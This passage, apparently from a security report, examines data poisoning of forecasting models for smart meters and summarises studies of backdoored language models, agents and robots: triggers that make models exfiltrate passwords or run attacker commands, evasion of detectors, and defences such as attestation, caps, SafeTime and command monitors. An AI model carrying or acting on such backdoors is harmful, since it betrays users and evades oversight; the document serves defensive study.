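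A seal makes it harder to open a device or move its sensor without leaving a trace. For wireless sensing, Kortz and colleagues recommend the broader measure of keeping attackers out of the space around the devices so that they can't install a metasurface.

Tachographs also had seals, which approved workshops put on the motion sensor and the cab unit after installing them. The European Commission's 2011 assessment found that seal quality varied widely between countries, that some seals were easy to forge and that people could buy fakes online. Someone who wanted to cheat therefore needed only a fake seal or a cooperative workshop. When authorities chose workshops for digital tachographs, they tried to exclude those with a history of fraud. By one estimate, these were about 30% of the workshops that had handled the older models, and some transport companies still ran their own workshops.

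Even a perfect seal protects only what is inside it. It can't stop someone from aiming a laser at a microphone from across a room, or undo changes made to the sensor before installation. Seals are also of little use on a phone, because its owner can legitimately take it anywhere and point its camera at anything.

Seals work better when someone checks them. The Netherlands told the European Commission that it randomly checked workshops immediately after they had calibrated a tachograph. A nearby inspector would have the workshop repeat the calibration and compare the results. A dishonest workshop therefore risked being caught on every job, though the method requires enough inspectors to make a visit likely.

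## How little bad data is enough, and what can catch it?

Someone who runs a cable around a meter corrupts the data from one home out of thousands, which may or may not be enough to harm the forecasting model. The best evidence on how much bad data it takes comes from studies of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

### 250 documents

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, uses text from the public web. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed percentage of this text. Larger models train on more text, so if success depended on the percentage, poisoning them would take far more documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports a large experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that tested whether a fixed number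 of documents would be enough.

They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). These documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

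In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor, while 100 never did. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result with fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that adapts a model to a task. They trained an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed to create the backdoor.

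Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant, though. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Anthropic adds that attackers usually struggle to get any data into the training set. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. A compromised meter gives an attacker a somewhat similar opportunity, because it sends the utility a new reading every hour.

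### Does the number hold up?

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to plant a more complicated backdoor, which uploads the user's passwords once the date reaches a chosen year. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but more were needed. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750, and 750 weren't enough even when they made up 49% of the data. The attacker here is the model's publisher, who controls all the training.

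In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pretraining that made an AI agent run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived all the clean training that followed. With a rare string of characters as the trigger and about 500,000 poisoned documents, their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 20% of test prompts. With 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Even 2,500 documents is ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish.

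How well poisoning works also depends on the model. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter model largely resisted a backdoor that worked on both smaller and larger ones. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a larger model needed fewer poisoned examples than a smaller one. So there doesn't seem to be a universal number of poisoned examples that is enough, but in several experiments adding clean data gave little protection.

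An attacker who wants to make a forecaster worse overall, however, probably can't do it with a few hundred records among millions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a language model's ordinary performance worsens approximately as a power law in the poisoned share of its training data.

Clean data can even help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists without that name to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the other test prompts. They suggest that the contrast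 with clean examples lets the model connect the odd behaviour with the name. They found the same effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Someone who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

### Robots and power grids

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a real robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. To 320 clean recordings they added three that paired a trigger word with a fixed arm position. The arm then failed in all 90 attempts when the instruction contained the word, and succeeded about half the time when it didn't, as it had before the poisoning. A single poisoned recording reduced success with the trigger word to 6.7%. Even without poisoning, the word lowered success to 27.8%.

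The poisoned recordings were edited copies of genuine ones. If the robot had signed the images, instruction and commands together, they would have failed verification. But a contributor with a robot could stage a bad demonstration, and the robot would sign it.

Other robot experiments used similarly small datasets. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced five of 500 demonstrations, and *State Backdoor* (2026) poisoned 10 of the 100 recordings in each of its datasets. These numbers are far below 250, but the shares, 1% and 10%, are far larger than in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. Bühler and Schutera say it is an open question whether a near-constant number of poisoned recordings would be enough for larger robot datasets. They estimate that if success depends on the share instead, an attacker would have to poison about 230 recordings in a public collection of 22,900.

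In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in power-grid models that forecast local energy resources such as solar power. In one simulated case, the trigger made the model overestimate solar power. The grid then stored too little energy, interrupted electric car charging and had to buy electricity when it was most expensive.

It is not yet known how many bad recordings it would take to poison a model trained on brain signals or driving footage. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) warn in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* that worryingly little research exists on the security of brain-computer interfaces.

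### The arithmetic for a fleet of meters

Suppose 10,000 meters each send 24 readings a day for 30 days. The utility collects

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7,200,000 records.

If 250 of them are poisoned, their share is

250 / 7,200,000 ≈ 0.0035%.

One genuine meter supplies 24 records a day, or 720 in 30 days, so it could send 250 bad ones in under 11 days, all with valid attestation evidence.

The figure of 250 comes from an experiment on language models, not meters, and is used here only as an illustration. A poisoned document in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a meter reading is a single number. But a forecasting model uses each reading in many training examples. If it learns to predict the next 12 hours from the previous 12, one altered reading appears in 24 examples, sometimes as an input and sometimes as a label. Eleven altered readings, spaced well apart, would then affect 264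 examples.

### What attestation adds even so

Attestation mainly helps against poisoning by tying the records to a set of devices that the utility can count, even if one genuine meter could be enough to poison the model.

Without device identities, an attacker with a laptop can invent as many meters as the attack requires, which is known as a Sybil attack. If each device has its own key, as Bagley and colleagues recommend, the attacker needs a real device or a stolen key for every identity.

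This makes it possible to enforce a cap on how many records each device contributes. The table shows how many meters an attacker would need to supply 250 records from our fleet under different caps.

| Records used per meter | Records in the dataset | Meters needed for 250 bad records |
|---|---|---|
| 720 (no cap) | 7,200,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 24 | 240,000 | 11 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 25 |
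| 1 | 10,000 | 250 |

A cap of 24 discards about 97% of the readings, including good ones, which may make the forecaster less accurate. It also leaves each meter's share of the dataset at one in 10,000, so it only helps against attacks that depend on the number of bad records.

How hard it is to get a fake identity depends on the device. With a cap of 10 per device, someone poisoning a dataset collected from phones would need only 25 phones, which a device farm could easily supply. Extra meters are harder to get because the utility knows which ones it installed and where. But malware that exploits a flaw in the meters' approved software could take over thousands of genuine identities at once, and the cap would then do very little.

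Device identities also help after an attack. If an inspector finds a cable bypassing a meter, the utility can delete that meter's 720 records and retrain the model, much as it would after revoking a key.

Some evidence from web security suggests that knowing where data came from helps against poisoning. *WAPP* (2026) describes a firewall that learns from live traffic what normal requests look like. For one form field, learning failed when 0.5% of the traffic was malicious. On a separate test dataset, filtering the traffic by seven signals, including the diversity of its sources, raised a score for resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. Source diversity is a weak signal if attackers can invent sources, so it should be more useful when each source is an attested device.

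### Comparing devices with one another

Robust aggregation rules such as Krum compare model updates, but a utility that trains centrally has more information because it can compare the readings themselves.

Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, developed a method called SafeTime for forecasting data. To plant a backdoor in a forecaster, an attacker has to show it the same kind of false continuation after the trigger many times over. SafeTime looks for this repetition without knowing the trigger:

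1. It finds movements in the data that are unusual for the time of day.
2. It checks whether their shape recurs more than the data from the same time on other days would suggest, both within one series and across several.
3. It predicts each suspicious series from the others and checks whether the odd pattern is still there in what they can't explain.
4. It replaces the values that the model should learn to predict for that series with estimates from the unflagged series.

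Tests of SafeTime used road traffic, weather and electricity data, with attackers altering 30% of the series. SafeTime flagged 2,759 of the 2,765 attacked series and wrongly flagged 124 others. Under one well-known attack, the trigger pulled an extra 64% of forecasts closer to the attacker's target than to the truth, and SafeTime reduced that to 1.3%.

SafeTime works best when the series resemble one another. In the electricity dataset, the other series explained about 93% of the variation in a typical one, and SafeTime wrongly flagged three of 321 clean series. In the weather dataset, it wrongly flagged eight of 21. Individual homes are probably less predictable than the series in the electricity dataset, so a fleet of household meters might produce more false alarms.

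SafeTime can also miss a backdoor in a single series. Obioma and colleagues tested an attacker who ran SafeTime in advance and gave up every series it flagged. On the electricity data, this left the attacker with only one of 96 series, but the backdoor in that series survived almost unchanged. The attacker could then corrupt that series' forecast, which is worth much less to them than corrupting a city's. Still, the fleet arithmetic gives reason to worry about a single compromised meter. At the other extreme, if malware alters most of the meters, too few clean ones remain for comparison.

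Neither case requires a backdoor. A utility could check for a cable around the meter by comparing the total usage reported by the homes on a street with the reading from a meter at the transformer that supplies them. If the homes report 14 kWh in total and the transformer delivered 20 kWh, ordinary losses are unlikely to explain the difference. This wouldn't identify the home, but the inspector would know which street to visit.

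### Filtering the data

A filter that examines readings one at a time has to find very few bad ones among millions. Suppose it catches 99% of poisoned readings and wrongly removes 1% of good ones. If 250 of our 7.2 million readings are poisoned, it would remove about 248 bad readings and 72,000 good ones. Many of those good readings would be unusual ones that the forecaster needs.

A filter that misses 1% of bad readings can also miss too many. An attacker with 35 meters could send 25,200 bad readings in a month, and about 252 would get through. Hu and colleagues say that filters for web text also need to catch nearly everything. If the utility capped the readings it used at 24 per meter, the 35 meters could contribute at most 840, and about eight would get past the filter.

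Even 99% is optimistic for a careful attack. Chen and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors on their poisoned grid data, and both scored about 0.50, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.82 on three earlier attacks. Some of those attacks also produced physically impossible data, such as solar power at night, which a simple rule would catch. Chen and colleagues designed their attack to avoid this.

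### Testing the finished model

If bad data gets through, the utility may still be able to find the backdoor in the trained model, but ordinary accuracy tests help little. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the backdoored forecasters were almost as accurate on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one. In Pallakonda and colleagues' poisoned models, 18 standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with other tests. In one, they made the model's choice of words more random, which caused the hidden command to appear without the trigger. In another, they compared the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way, which few outsiders could do.

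They also built a monitor that checks each of the agent's commands before it runs. It caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, but the test used only one malicious command, repeated in different conversations. A utility could do something similar by comparing each forecast with one from a much simpler model before buying power. That might catch an absurd forecast, but probably not one an attacker designed to look plausible.

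*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how many examples an attacker needs to plant a trigger rule with how many a defender needs to work the rule out. The two numbers were close, which is somewhat encouraging, though the attacker never needed more than the defender. However, the defender's examples were correctly labeled to show which inputs set off the backdoor, and a utility that suspects its forecasting model has a backdoor does not have such labels.

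### The privacy cost

Caps, comparisons and deletions all require the utility to know which records came from the same meter. Over several months, those records can also reveal when a household gets up, goes to work and takes its holidays.

Unlike the utility, the contractor who trains the forecaster doesn't need to know whose records they are. The utility could replace each meter's number with a random code before handing over the data, and the contractor could still apply a cap or delete one meter's records. But the code still links all of a home's readings, and their pattern may be enough to identify the home. Bagley and colleagues cite work in which newer machine learning methods re-identified supposedly anonymous chest X-rays and heart recordings with high accuracy. They advise organisations to base how long they keep data on what future methods might extract from it.

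That advice conflicts with the need to keep evidence in case a key turns out to be stolen. Changing the codes every month would be a compromise. The contractor could still enforce a monthly cap, but if an inspector found a tampered meter in June, nobody could find its January records without a list linking each meter's codes. The utility could give that list to a separate organisation, which would look up a meter only after seeing evidence of tampering.
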